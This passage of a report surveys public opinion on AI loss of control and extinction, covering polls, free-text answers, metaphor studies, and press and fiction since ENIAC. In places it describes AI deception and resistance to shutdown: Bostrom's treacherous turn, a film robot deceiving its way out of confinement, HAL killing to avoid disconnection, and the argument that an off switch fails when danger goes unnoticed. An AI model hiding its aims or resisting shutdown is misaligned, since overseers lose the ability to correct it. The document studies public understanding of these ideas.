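YouGov also lets people answer "not sure", and 18% did, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no view on human survival. Excluding these people raises concern to 54% in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 20. The softer wording of Quinnipiac's question probably explains much of the rest.

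A ranking question has its own quirks. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Elsewhere in the West the pattern was much the same: according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, between 9% and 16% in each country chose robots or AI, and between 53% and 65% chose nuclear war. Among Americans, Republicans (18%) picked AI slightly more often than Democrats (12%), the reverse of the ABC result. But 56% of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left them with fewer to spend on AI. (Another 3% of respondents chose a zombie apocalypse, so not every answer in an online survey is a considered one.)

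### How much has changed

The best-known early survey is Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), for which YouGov questioned 2,000 US adults in June 2018. Respondents had to suppose that machines could one day do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and then predict the long-run effect on humanity. About 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and 22% expected the effect to be bad on balance. Having respondents assume that such machines could exist was useful because it largely set aside whether they believed anyone would build superhuman AI. Most later polls don't include this assumption.

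In Rethink Priorities' poll of April 2023, about 9% of US adults thought human extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. The longer deadline alone more than doubled the figure, which is another reason not to read the 27% in Jain's poll as a rise since 2023.

The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which ran in 2021 and 2023, is less useful here because it is mainly about whether people think AI could have feelings and deserve moral consideration. In 2023, 63% of US adults surveyed supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, but that result is about preventing such AI.

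Pollsters can show a trend only by repeating a question word for word, and they have done this with one question about extinction. In spring 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov they were very concerned that AI would end the human race. Three years later the figure was again 18%, although the technology had improved greatly.

That comparison stops before the alarming news of summer 2026, and opinion may have moved since. Quinnipiac's polling suggests that it didn't move much. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little different from the result in March. But people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about AI's effect on daily life.

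Believing that AI may end humanity has also had little effect on which issues voters say matter to them. In Jain's poll, 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, almost all (25% of the whole sample) did not name it. The remaining 2% or so are about one in fourteen of those who expect extinction, which is hardly more than the rate among voters in general. Perhaps these people think the danger is decades away, or agreed with the pollster without having thought about it much, or think politicians can do nothing about it. Only the last explanation would mean that they feel hopeless about preventing extinction.

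### Losing control gradually

People worry more about handing over control bit by bit than about extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 57% were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" and another 23% were somewhat concerned. Of the fifteen possible effects listed, only deepfakes made more people very concerned (63%). In the same survey, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race.

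The ABC poll shows the same order. According to The Pulse of NH, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed, as did 67% of people under 50.

In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a smaller but more detailed study by the website Clearer Thinking. In October 2025, it recruited 403 people in the US through an online platform and asked them to rate sixteen concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh. Superintelligence, defined as an AI that far surpasses humans in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, ranked thirteenth. It was just below people secretly passing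 off AI's work as their own and just above low-quality AI content.

The ranking is approximate because many neighbouring items have overlapping confidence intervals. Only the top three scored clearly higher than the bottom twelve. Superintelligence still averaged more than 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as did every other item except the possibility that AI itself might suffer.

Half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern. The other half also read a longer description. For superintelligence, this included much of the specialists' argument that a system told to make as much money as possible would have a reason to stop anyone from interfering, that nobody knows how to build one that people can perfectly control, and that the result could be the end of all life. Across all sixteen concerns, the average score was only 0.14 higher among those who read the longer text, a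 difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero. This doesn't rule out a larger effect for superintelligence.

The study also found that people who worry about one of these things tend to worry about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. CBS News similarly found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. People who tell pollsters that they fear losing control of AI are therefore partly expressing a general dislike of it, so the ranking of concerns is more informative than the level of any one of them.

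In three surveys with different samples and questions, gradual loss of control troubled more people, or troubled them more, than sudden, final loss. This isn't surprising, since people already see software choose their news and screen their job applications, but nobody has seen AI destroy a civilisation. Most of them are probably not imagining the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which taking back control would do people too much harm. For example, a voter who wants a human to check a loan decision can be very worried about oversight and still quite confident that a new law would restore it.

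### Which of the three beliefs the questions reach

Of the three beliefs in the formula, pollsters have the most data on B. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so eventually, and 27% thought it unlikely. The Future of Life Institute got 67% with a more leading question.

Yet "more intelligent than people" may mean much less to the public than to specialists. YouGov also asked how AI would compare with professionals at particular tasks in ten years' time. Only 14% expected it to be better at running a business, 17% at writing legislation and 28% at scientific research. The answers for AI's abilities today were nearly the same (12%, 12% and 26%). These answers don't strictly contradict the belief that AI will eventually become more intelligent than people, since "eventually" allows more time than a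 decade. Still, many of the people who expect this seem to have in mind something that knows a great deal but can't run a company. It would be easy to feel confident of resisting an AI like that, and such confidence would not show how people expect to fare against the machine that Bostrom or MIRI describes.

Poll questions about H, the belief that such a machine would act against humans, include the CBS question about AI models harming people on their own and YouGov's British question about how a superintelligence would treat people. The World Economic Forum (2023) also reports an Ipsos survey of 24,471 adults in 34 countries. On average across these countries, 27% thought that a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year. The figure was much higher in India, Indonesia and China.

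The question about a rogue AI program is the closest thing to an international poll question about losing control of AI, since a rogue program is one that has escaped someone's control. But such a program could cause problems for only a week before engineers delete it. The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. In Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025), Indonesia tied with Singapore for the highest share expecting AI to destroy many jobs (76%), so Indonesians may expect more disruption of every kind.

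In its 2025 surveys, the Pew Research Center asked Americans how much control they have, and want, over the use of AI in their own lives. Someone who wants more of this kind of control may only want to turn off a feature on their phone, so the answers don't necessarily show concern about AI escaping human control.

*California Insider*, a news outlet, asked its readers whether they agreed that humans will be able to maintain control over increasingly advanced AI. In its *Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, 69% disagreed and only about 11% agreed. The respondents were a pessimistic group, as 79% also expected AI systems to act against human interests at some point. A habit of agreeing with survey statements can't explain the 69%, because the pessimistic answer was to disagree. But the readers chose to take part, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to the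 wider public. The question was also about maintaining control, not regaining it once lost.

Questions about extinction combine all three beliefs, but the strongest answers set a minimum for F, the chance that resistance fails. If the 17% in Politico's poll meant that a hostile machine will almost certainly destroy humanity, about one American in six thinks resistance would be practically hopeless. By the same reasoning, the 27% in Jain's poll must all think resistance would probably fail. But Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about human misuse than about autonomous AI, so many of those in the Politico and Jain polls may have been thinking of a war or an engineered disease instead, and we can't tell from the polls how many.

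None of the representative polls here asks whether people could defeat a hostile AI or switch it off. Researchers at New York University have come closer, with survey questions about turning AI off. A pollster could measure F with one extra question: if a superhuman AI existed and had turned against humans, how likely is it that humans would stop it?

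## Free-text answers and interviews: how people picture it

In free-text survey answers, people sometimes volunteer a view on whether anyone could resist a hostile AI. One respondent wrote "You can't hide" in one of the surveys that the blogger leogao ran in 2025 and 2026 for *My hobby*. Respondents picked the risks from AI that worried them and could add others in their own words.

Losing control of AI worried 57% of them, about as many as job losses and lower wages (56%) and far more than military use (37%). This surprised the blogger, who had expected most people to find loss of control a weird, abstract idea. Perhaps many of them weren't thinking of a superhuman machine. Even in the later of leogao's two polls on the question, only 35% thought superhuman AI would ever be possible. If the samples were similar, at least 22% of respondents (57 minus 35) worried about losing control of AI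 without believing that a superhuman one was possible. (The pollster's terms of service forbid customers to publish results under its name, so readers have to take leogao's word for these figures.)

### A robot that sees through walls

Only a few people typed anything into the "other" box. One of them wrote that nobody could hide from a robot that was more intelligent than humans and "can see through walls etc". The blogger called this a "shockingly accurate" description of how hopeless it would be to fight back. The blogger singled it out as a favourite, so it doesn't show how common the view is.

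The respondent's account starts when the machine already exists and is after someone, so B and H have come true and only F is left. The machine has a body and is looking for one person, who has no army or engineers to help and apparently no neighbours. The respondent mentions the machine's intelligence, but it wins because it can see through walls, which would make even a fairly unintelligent robot hard to hide from.

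Specialists who expect people to lose give different reasons. In MIRI's scenario, the superintelligence doesn't need to look for anyone, because people die as a side effect of what it builds. In Bostrom's, it doesn't need a body, because it can persuade people to act for it, and in his "treacherous turn" the machine is the one hiding, by concealing its aims. The respondent agrees with these specialists that people would lose, so leogao's praise is partly fair, but the respondent's reasoning has little in common with theirs.

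It bears on one expert argument, perhaps unintentionally. RAND's researchers thought an AI would find it very hard to cause extinction, partly because people live in so many places. But being spread out protects people only if a hostile machine can't find them all, and one with good enough sensors might. It would still need a great many robots to kill them.

### Why some people see no threat

Some people also wrote in free-text answers that someone would switch the machine off. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, which ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It recruited 1,101 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Two researchers sorted the replies of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a reply could count towards more than one.

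| Theme | Share of the 342 | People (approx.) | Typical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | 123 | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | 80 | AI won't wipe people out, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 21.6% | 74 | AI is still too limited to be a threat |
| Control | 8.8% | 30 | AI does what people program it to do |
| Benefits | 8.8% | 30 | AI will do a lot of good |
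| Not capable | 5.0% | 17 | AI has no consciousness, emotions or will of its own |
| Sci-fi | 2.9% | 10 | The idea comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | 2 | AI has no body |

The off switch comes up much less in these answers than in the writing of specialists, who have often argued that it wouldn't work. Of the ten replies that Rethink Priorities prints under "Control", five are about programming and only one is about shutting a computer down. The theme is therefore mostly a denial of H, and so is "Not capable". One person thought AI probably had no reason to take over because it doesn't feel emotion. MIRI answers this argument with its crabgrass comparison, in which builders clear plants without hating them.

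"Not yet" answers were about two and a half times as common as "Control" answers, and they may express more confidence about resistance. One person said they couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. Rethink Priorities found it striking that so many people thought the weakness of current AI was enough reason not to worry, and suggested that they might be assuming there would be time to respond later. If so, they are assuming that a dangerous system will give some warning and won't improve too fast for people to react, and specialists dispute both premises. These answers are from 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that fewer people might give them today.

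One of the two people who pointed out that AI has no body didn't see how it could possibly cause extinction "without a physical body". Both of them, like the person who couldn't hide, seem to think a machine would do harm with its limbs and eyes, but the three differ over whether AI will have any.

Rethink Priorities coded only the replies of people who disagreed with the statement, so these counts leave out those who agreed, the people most likely to have a catastrophe in mind. The researchers also warn that people may not know why they hold an opinion and may come up with a reason only when asked. Some may have used a chatbot. One reply under "Benefits" lists everything from "better decision-making" to "economic growth" and reads very much as though a chatbot wrote it.

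### What comes to mind without a list

Rethink Priorities tested how readily people in Britain think of AI as a cause of extinction. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, it asked 1,452 adults on Prolific to name the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. After weighting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids.

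The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini for the first round of coding. They drew up the categories themselves, partly from a pilot study. The model put each answer into a category and rated how well it fitted, then confirmed or disputed each choice in a separate step. People checked and corrected the results by hand, sorting the answers by the model's ratings to work faster. The researchers thought the model did very well but hadn't formally measured its accuracy. This is probably good enough for a task like telling "asteroid" from "robots".

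In answers this short, people name a threat but don't describe what it would do. The category for AI also included any mention of robots, so someone who feared an army of humanoid robots and someone who feared a program in a data centre would both count towards the 9%.

When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023, about 17% chose robots or AI. The gap is larger than it looks, because YouGov's respondents averaged about two choices each, while nearly everyone in the free-text study named three. Fewer choices per person should have lowered the scores of most items on YouGov's list, and climate change did score lower (38%). Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find extinction by AI plausible only once someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. Either way, a good deal of the concern in closed polls seems to depend on the pollster mentioning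 AI first.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) has the best sample of any of these studies, 5,023 US adults from a panel recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses. In June 2025, 57% of them rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, and were then asked for their main reason. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned false information, 17% mentioned doubts about people's ability to control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other misuse. The group that mentioned control is about one in ten of all adults.

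"Control" can mean several things here. The report's example comes from a man in his sixties who thought society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a worry about legislation. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew Research Center, read it the same way when she discussed the survey on the 80,000 Hours podcast. But the host, Rob Wiblin, summarised the whole category as "loss of control of AI", and a listener could easily think that 17% of the worried respondents had described an AI escaping human control.

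Some respondents probably pictured a hostile machine. Yam told 80,000 Hours that a "notable share" of the free-text answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, although she gave no figure. She described the films as being about a cyborg assassin and a supercomputer gone wrong. A respondent who has such a machine in mind has got as far as H, but isn't necessarily hopeless, because in both films a human eventually stops the machine.

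An interviewer can ask what someone means by "control", and Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* did this using the company's chatbot, Claude. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and over one week 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked about their hopes first, then whether anyone could develop AI in a way that went against their values, and adapted its follow-up questions to the replies. Claude also sorted the answers, often under more than one heading.

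Concerns about what Anthropic called existential risk came from 6.7% of people. This category covered AI becoming uncontrollable or superintelligent, having aims at odds with humanity's, or causing extinction. More than three times as many people (21.9%) were worried about human autonomy, which covered AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and companies or employers forcing AI on them. Unreliable answers (26.7%) and jobs (22.3%) were more common concerns.

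These people probably fear AI less than average, since they like it enough to use it. But many work with software and know specialist terms such as "alignment", which means giving an AI system the aims its makers intend. An American software engineer said that if someone builds superintelligence "without solving alignment, then nobody gets to grow up". Few people in a street interview would put it that way. Someone who fears AI taking over might also decline to discuss it with an AI, particularly one owned by an AI company.

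Even so, the ratio of 21.9% to 6.7% suggests an answer to leogao's puzzle. If respondents in general resemble Claude users, most people who tick "losing control of AI" on a list are thinking of decisions made without them, and only a minority are thinking of a machine that nobody can stop. That would also explain why so many people worry about losing control of AI without believing in superhuman AI.

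### Metaphors for AI

People may picture AI in ways they would never mention in an answer about risk. To learn about these pictures, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans on Prolific to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They recruited 12,933 people between May 2023 and August 2024 and kept 11,790 replies. The excluded replies included 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's own. Software grouped the remaining replies by meaning into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged into 20 main metaphors.

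The most common comparisons were to a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). None of the 20 is an enemy or a conqueror. The most hostile is a thief who steals people's work, with 57 replies. People mostly mentioned danger as a possibility within friendlier comparisons. One person likened AI to a tame wolf, "really cool but has potential to be dangerous", and another to a gentle dog that might suddenly bite. Someone who chose a genie said that it can create good and bad things.

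Robots, genies, animals, gods and self-spreading lifeforms together account for 1,964 replies, about 17% of the total. That is a very generous upper limit on the share of people who picture AI as something with a will of its own that could escape their control, because many of these comparisons are harmless, such as dogs learning tricks or a tree of knowledge. The researchers also asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*, which steered people away from danger.

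Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for warmth by measuring how close its wording was to lists of warm and cold words. This score rose by 41% over the period, as more people compared AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant and fewer to a computer. The method misjudges some single replies, rating "It grinds my gears" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Averages over thousands of replies are more reliable, but the increase in comparisons to friends and teachers is easier to interpret than the score.

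A metaphor can suggest what to do about its subject. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus were more likely to prefer rehabilitation than people who read about it as a beast. By the same logic, people who picture AI as a tool might think they can put it down, and those who picture a child, a wolf or a genie might think they can raise it, train it or word their requests carefully. People who picture a god would see very little they could do. One respondent described AI as a deity that makes decisions on a grand scale but lacks empathy and morality, which is close to the superintelligence that pessimists describe.

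Yet the 141 people who compared AI to a god tended to trust it more than others did, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender, ethnicity and how much they used AI. So people can see AI as vastly superior without fearing it. They might agree that fighting it would be hopeless but also see no reason to fight it.

### Who acts, and what people do in reply

The answers can be sorted by who acts, how quickly, and what people do about it. The labels below are for convenience, and the counts can't be ranked against each other because the samples are too different.

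| Picture | Who acts, and how | Speed | What people do | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuer | A robot with superior senses hunts people | Sudden | Hide, in vain | One answer in *My hobby* |
| Film machine | A computer or cyborg turns on people | Sudden | Usually not stated | "Notable share" of answers to Pew Research Center, no figure |
| Obedient program | Programmers decide what AI does | – | Program it well, regulate it, or switch it off | 8.8% of 342 sceptics (Rethink Priorities) |
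| Runaway technology | Developers move faster than lawmakers | Years | Regulate, too late | One printed example; 17% of those who saw high risks mentioned control (Pew Research Center) |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Developers build a system with the wrong aims | Not stated | Solve the problem beforehand | One quotation; 6.7% raised existential risk of any kind (Anthropic) |
| Dependence | People hand over thinking and decisions | Gradual | Go along with it | 27% of those who saw high risks (Pew Research Center); 21.9% on autonomy (Anthropic) |
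| Weapon | Criminals or governments use AI on people | Either | Usually not stated | 11% of those who saw high risks (Pew Research Center); 13% (Anthropic) |
| Genie or wolf | A powerful creature serves people, for now | Not stated | Bargain with it or tame it | 498 genies and 210 animals among 11,790 metaphors, many harmless (Cheng and colleagues) |

In the most common pictures, people let their own abilities decline or use AI against each other, and no machine becomes hostile. F doesn't apply to these pictures, and someone who holds one may never have considered whether a hostile machine could be beaten.

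In their answers, people mention the methods that specialists worry about most, but they picture humans using them. Bostrom's superpowers include hacking and social manipulation. In *My hobby*, 66% were worried about fraud and cybercrime and 70% about misinformation and deepfakes, which draw on much the same skills. A man in his forties told Pew Research Center that AI could fake anyone's face and voice, and that this was dangerous "in the hands of criminals". He would only have to imagine the software doing this for its own purposes to reach Bostrom's argument. When people imagine a machine acting for itself, they tend to give it a body and leave these skills out.

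None of the replies that Rethink Priorities and Pew Research Center print describes anything like the treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well for years and then attacks. The dog that might suddenly bite is probably the closest comparison in these studies, although a dog doesn't plan its attack. This is a large omission because the specialists' case against the off switch depends mainly on people not noticing the danger in time. Someone who has never considered that a machine might hide its aims has good reason to trust the switch.

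Those replies also don't describe people fighting a machine or negotiating with it. No respondent suggests using one AI system against another, although this may be the critics' best argument. The hopeless respondent pictures facing the robot alone, and the confident one pictures turning off a single computer. Specialists on both sides of the debate argue about a contest between many copies of an AI and an opposing group of governments, companies and whatever AI systems stay loyal.

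Lay respondents' views are closer to the experts' on whether people would have the will to act. The man who told Pew Research Center that society would be too slow expected technology to advance faster than anyone could foresee its effects, which would make policies and laws extremely hard to put in place. MIRI says something similar about why clear evidence of danger may not lead to an international halt. But the Pew respondent was writing about social upheaval in general, and he despaired about prevention.

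Dependence is the form of losing control that people can most easily describe from experience. In Anthropic's interviews, 17% worried that AI would weaken people's ability to think, and nearly half of these had seen it happen, in themselves or in others. A student in Japan said of the boundary between their own thinking and the chatbot's that "it feels like Claude is drawing the line". People also have fairly firm views about which decisions should stay with humans. In the Pew Research Center survey, 60% wanted AI to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and 27% would accept one.

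In Kulveit and colleagues' theory of gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people lose power because companies and states stop needing them, which could happen even if people stayed mentally sharp. A few people in Anthropic's interviews came close to this idea, but their answers were coded under other headings. Someone in Britain, whose answer was filed under malicious use, said that at present "a human has to sit and decide" to harm someone, and that without this step people could do more harm and sleep better. Kulveit and colleagues similarly count soldiers' ability to refuse among the things that keep a state in check. An unemployed American, whose answer was filed under jobs, recalled how cars had replaced horses in city streets and said that people are now afraid "that they're the horses". The comparison fits the theory because the horses were replaced when they were no longer needed,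 without a fight or any decline in their ability to pull carts.

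## Press archives, fiction and early surveys: where the pictures come from

Some of the pictures people have of AI are much older than the technology. In 1963, when few Americans had touched a computer, Robert S. Lee, a social psychologist at IBM, completed a nationwide survey of beliefs about computers. He published the results in 1970 and described two sets of beliefs. One was that computers are a beneficial tool for science, industry and business. The other was that a computer is an "awesome thinking machine", too complex to understand and far more capable than a human.

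*ENIAC* (Martin, 1995), a study of how newspapers introduced computers to the public, lists some of the statements that went with the second view: that computers can think like a human being, that there is no limit to what they can do, that they make you feel machines can be smarter than people, and that "electronic brain machines" are strange and frightening.

These statements are mostly about how capable the machine is. The one about machines being frightening comes closest to H, the belief that a superhuman machine would act against humans, but people can find a machine frightening without expecting it to attack them. "No limit to what these machines can do" comes closest to F, since nobody could defeat a machine without limits, but many of the people who agreed with it in 1963 were probably thinking of long calculations.

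Lee found that the two views were independent, so if half the public leaned towards each, about a quarter would have leaned towards both. These people would have thought the computer was useful and also far beyond them, much like the people in Cheng and colleagues' study who compared AI to a god.

Martin cites surveys from 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which a significant number of people still thought of computers as "awesome thinking machines". Martin gives no percentages, so it isn't clear whether the view was becoming less common.

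### The electronic brain

Martin thinks people got the idea from newspapers. In February 1946 the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania invited reporters to see ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer built in secret during the war. At the demonstration, it took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would need 30 seconds to reach its target. People with desk calculators needed three days for the same job.

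Reporters called ENIAC a magic brain, a wizard and a mechanical Einstein. One Philadelphia headline ran "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". Martin collected 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and sorted the words in their headlines. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring qualities were speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness. Newspapers passed over a group photograph of the eight men responsible for ENIAC in favor of pictures of a huge room full of wires and lights, in which the people looked small and seemed to be serving the machine. Martin compares these pictures to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927).

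The people who built computers objected. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, told a school pupil that a calculating machine could do only arithmetic, not algebra, and that a person had to work out the steps first. The physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to The Times in London to complain about the phrase "electronic brain". In November 1946, a newspaper reported that Alan Turing also rejected the idea that a machine could completely replace the human brain. Less than five years later, he told an audience in Manchester to expect machines to take control.

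Both lay reactions to AI described at the start of this report were already in the newspapers in 1946. Reporters described a mind greater than Einstein's, and engineers replied that the machine only did what someone had told it to do. Rethink Priorities' respondents were still giving the engineers' answer in 2023. By then it was less accurate, because developers now train AI systems on data instead of writing out every step.

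Martin's claim that the headlines shaped opinion for decades is plausible, but the evidence is mostly that the headlines came first and surveys later found similar ideas. Nobody compared people who had read the articles with people who hadn't, and people might have thought a machine that did three days' work in 20 seconds was intelligent even without the press coverage. The articles also came from court documents containing the personal papers of Mauchly and another computer pioneer, and the two men may have kept the more flattering ones. Martin cites research suggesting that the press contributes to people's attitudes but isn't their main cause, because readers interpret what they read according to what they already believe.

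Film-makers and cartoonists also took up the electronic brain. In 2000 a researcher looking through IBM's archives found boxes of newspaper cartoons and magazine articles from the 1950s and '60s that expressed a fear of computers, according to a Penn State article. The same article describes *Desk Set* (1957), a comedy in which an engineer installs a computer in a television network's research department. The computer fires the researchers, the head of the network and the engineer, who isn't on the payroll. According to *The Rise and Demise of the Electronic Brain*, computers on screen at the time typically solved impossibly difficult problems with very little input and tended to be condescending or sarcastic towards humans.

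Real computers added to the impression. On election night in 1952, the television network CBS used a computer called UNIVAC to forecast the result of the US presidential election. With about 5% of the votes counted, UNIVAC predicted a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower, whereas forecasters had expected his opponent to win narrowly. The engineers, who had full control of the machine, assumed it was wrong and held back its prediction for two hours, but the prediction was very nearly right.

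### Nobody escapes the computer

The American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and Time magazine surveyed the US public in 1971. Four years later, the magazine Creative Computing put some similar questions to 843 people in the United States and Germany. Ahl (1976), in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, reports that about a third of these respondents had some computer training or experience, surely a far higher share than in the general population. Also, 36% were students or were aged 20 or under, a group that the 1971 survey left out.

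| Statement | 1971, agreed | 1975 adults, agreed | 1975 young people, agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person cannot escape the influence of computers | About 92% | 92% | 67% |
| Computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number | 54% | 37% | 40% |
| Storing and checking credit data is a worthwhile use of computers | 75% | 64% | 64% |

Nearly everyone agreed that "a person cannot escape the influence of computers", which sounds a lot like the modern respondent who wrote "You can't hide." But Ahl concluded that people didn't feel particularly threatened by computers, and Creative Computing also reported that 80% of adults thought computers were best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks. Presumably, people meant that they couldn't escape the organisations that used computers, such as banks and credit agencies.

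The worries in the 1970s survey answers are therefore related to today's worry about gradual loss of control. If someone was denied a loan because of a database mistake, a clerk could correct the record, and nobody needed to fight the computer.

The share of people who thought computers dehumanized society fell by 17 points between the surveys, which Ahl read as growing optimism. The drop may only reflect differences between the samples, since people who know how to use computers are likely to feel less dehumanized by them. But approval of computerized credit records also fell, by 11 points, when a sample more favorable to computers should have raised it. People may have become more relaxed about computers in general while growing more suspicious of their use for credit records.

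Young people were less likely than adults to think that computers were inescapable, but felt more threatened by them. They also expected computers to do more, and only 57% thought computers were best suited to repetitive tasks. Creative Computing suggested that young people might be more afraid because they pictured computers taking over some human decisions. If so, their fear depended on how much they thought a computer could do. The "Not yet" answers to Rethink Priorities suggest that the same is true of AI.

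### Thirty years of the New York Times

Surveys from different decades rarely repeat a question, so long-term change is easier to trace in a newspaper's continuous archive. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. They found more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to label them.

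Three workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They then ticked any of eight hopes and seven concerns it expressed. The hopes included better healthcare and less work, and the concerns included job losses, military uses and loss of control. Fast and Horvitz defined loss of control as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, "e.g., Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". Skynet is the military computer network in the *Terminator* films. A separate concern covered a harmful "singularity" (runaway technological change) in which humans are replaced or killed.

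The share of articles about AI that expressed a fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the archive. Articles about AI also became much more common after 2009, so the number expressing this fear rose even more than the share did.

The tripling starts from a very low level. Workers found loss of control in 231 paragraphs over thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, and the archive covers only the last four years of the 1980s. A few more or fewer articles in those years could change the ratio considerably.

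The labels are also fairly loose, because one worker's vote was enough. Fast and Horvitz checked the paragraphs labelled for a different concern, military uses, and found that 81% of the labels were right with one vote. Requiring two votes removed all the mistakes but also lost 41% of the correct labels. If the labels for loss of control were equally accurate, about 187 of the 231 would be correct. They may well be less accurate, since a military use is easier to recognise in a paragraph than a loss of control. Even so, mistakes wouldn't produce a rising trend unless they became more frequent over time.

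Fast and Horvitz quote a paragraph from 2009 that shows how broad the label was. In it, a reporter described a debate among computer scientists about whether to limit research that might make people lose control of computer systems, which did work ranging "from waging war to chatting with customers on the phone". This scenario resembles Skynet less than it does the gradual loss of control that pollsters ask about when they mention human oversight of decisions.

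The computer scientists had met at Asilomar in California, at a meeting Eric Horvitz co-chaired. He and Fast note that coverage of AI grew rapidly after a front-page story about the meeting and after advances in neural networks, though they don't claim to know the cause. A 2015 article they quote is about the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. So at least some of the growing fear in the newspaper came from reporters passing on the worries of scientists and famous people. Readers who picked up the idea of losing control from these articles got it second-hand from specialists, probably without most of the argument.

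To see whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz used the labelled paragraphs to train a program to recognise concern about loss of control from the words in a text. They ran it on every post on Reddit, a discussion website, that mentioned "artificial intelligence" between 2010 and 2015. In a sample of 100 posts that the program picked out, about 80% expressed the concern. The trend on Reddit was similar to the newspaper's, but this is only modest support because Reddit's users often discuss the news, so the same stories could have produced both trends.

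In most of the thirty years, the New York Times published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones, and its coverage was never mainly pessimistic. This fits the opinion polls in which many people agree that AI might end humanity but few name it as an important issue. A regular reader would have come across the danger occasionally, usually alongside good news about self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

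### How the stories end

The two films in Fast and Horvitz's definition suggest very different answers about whether people could resist. In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with robots. The survivors organise an army and defeat it, so Skynet sends a cyborg back in time to kill their leader's mother. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot confined to a remote house persuades a visitor to help her escape, while hiding what she plans to do to him. She escapes and leaves him locked in. She wins through charm and patience, which is much closer to Bostrom's treacherous turn and Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment than anything Skynet does.

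In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), two astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, their ship's computer. HAL reads their lips through the window and kills one of them, and the other only just manages to get back into the ship and disconnect it. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), people fail to shut the machines down. An American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, and the two threaten the world with nuclear missiles. They detect and punish an attempt to disarm the missiles, and are still in charge when the film ends.

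Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", is bleaker still. The robots kill every human but one, then discover that they face extinction too, because someone has burned the formula for making more robots. RAND's researchers raised much the same problem about maintenance a century later.

Bostrom's complaint that plots need a machine a small team can beat fits *The Terminator* and *2001*, but writers have been imagining human defeat for at least a hundred years. Several of these stories of defeat include steps from the specialists' argument, such as machines that hide their plans or combine against people. Those steps are almost absent from the free-text answers, so people seem to remember what the machine looked like better than how it won.

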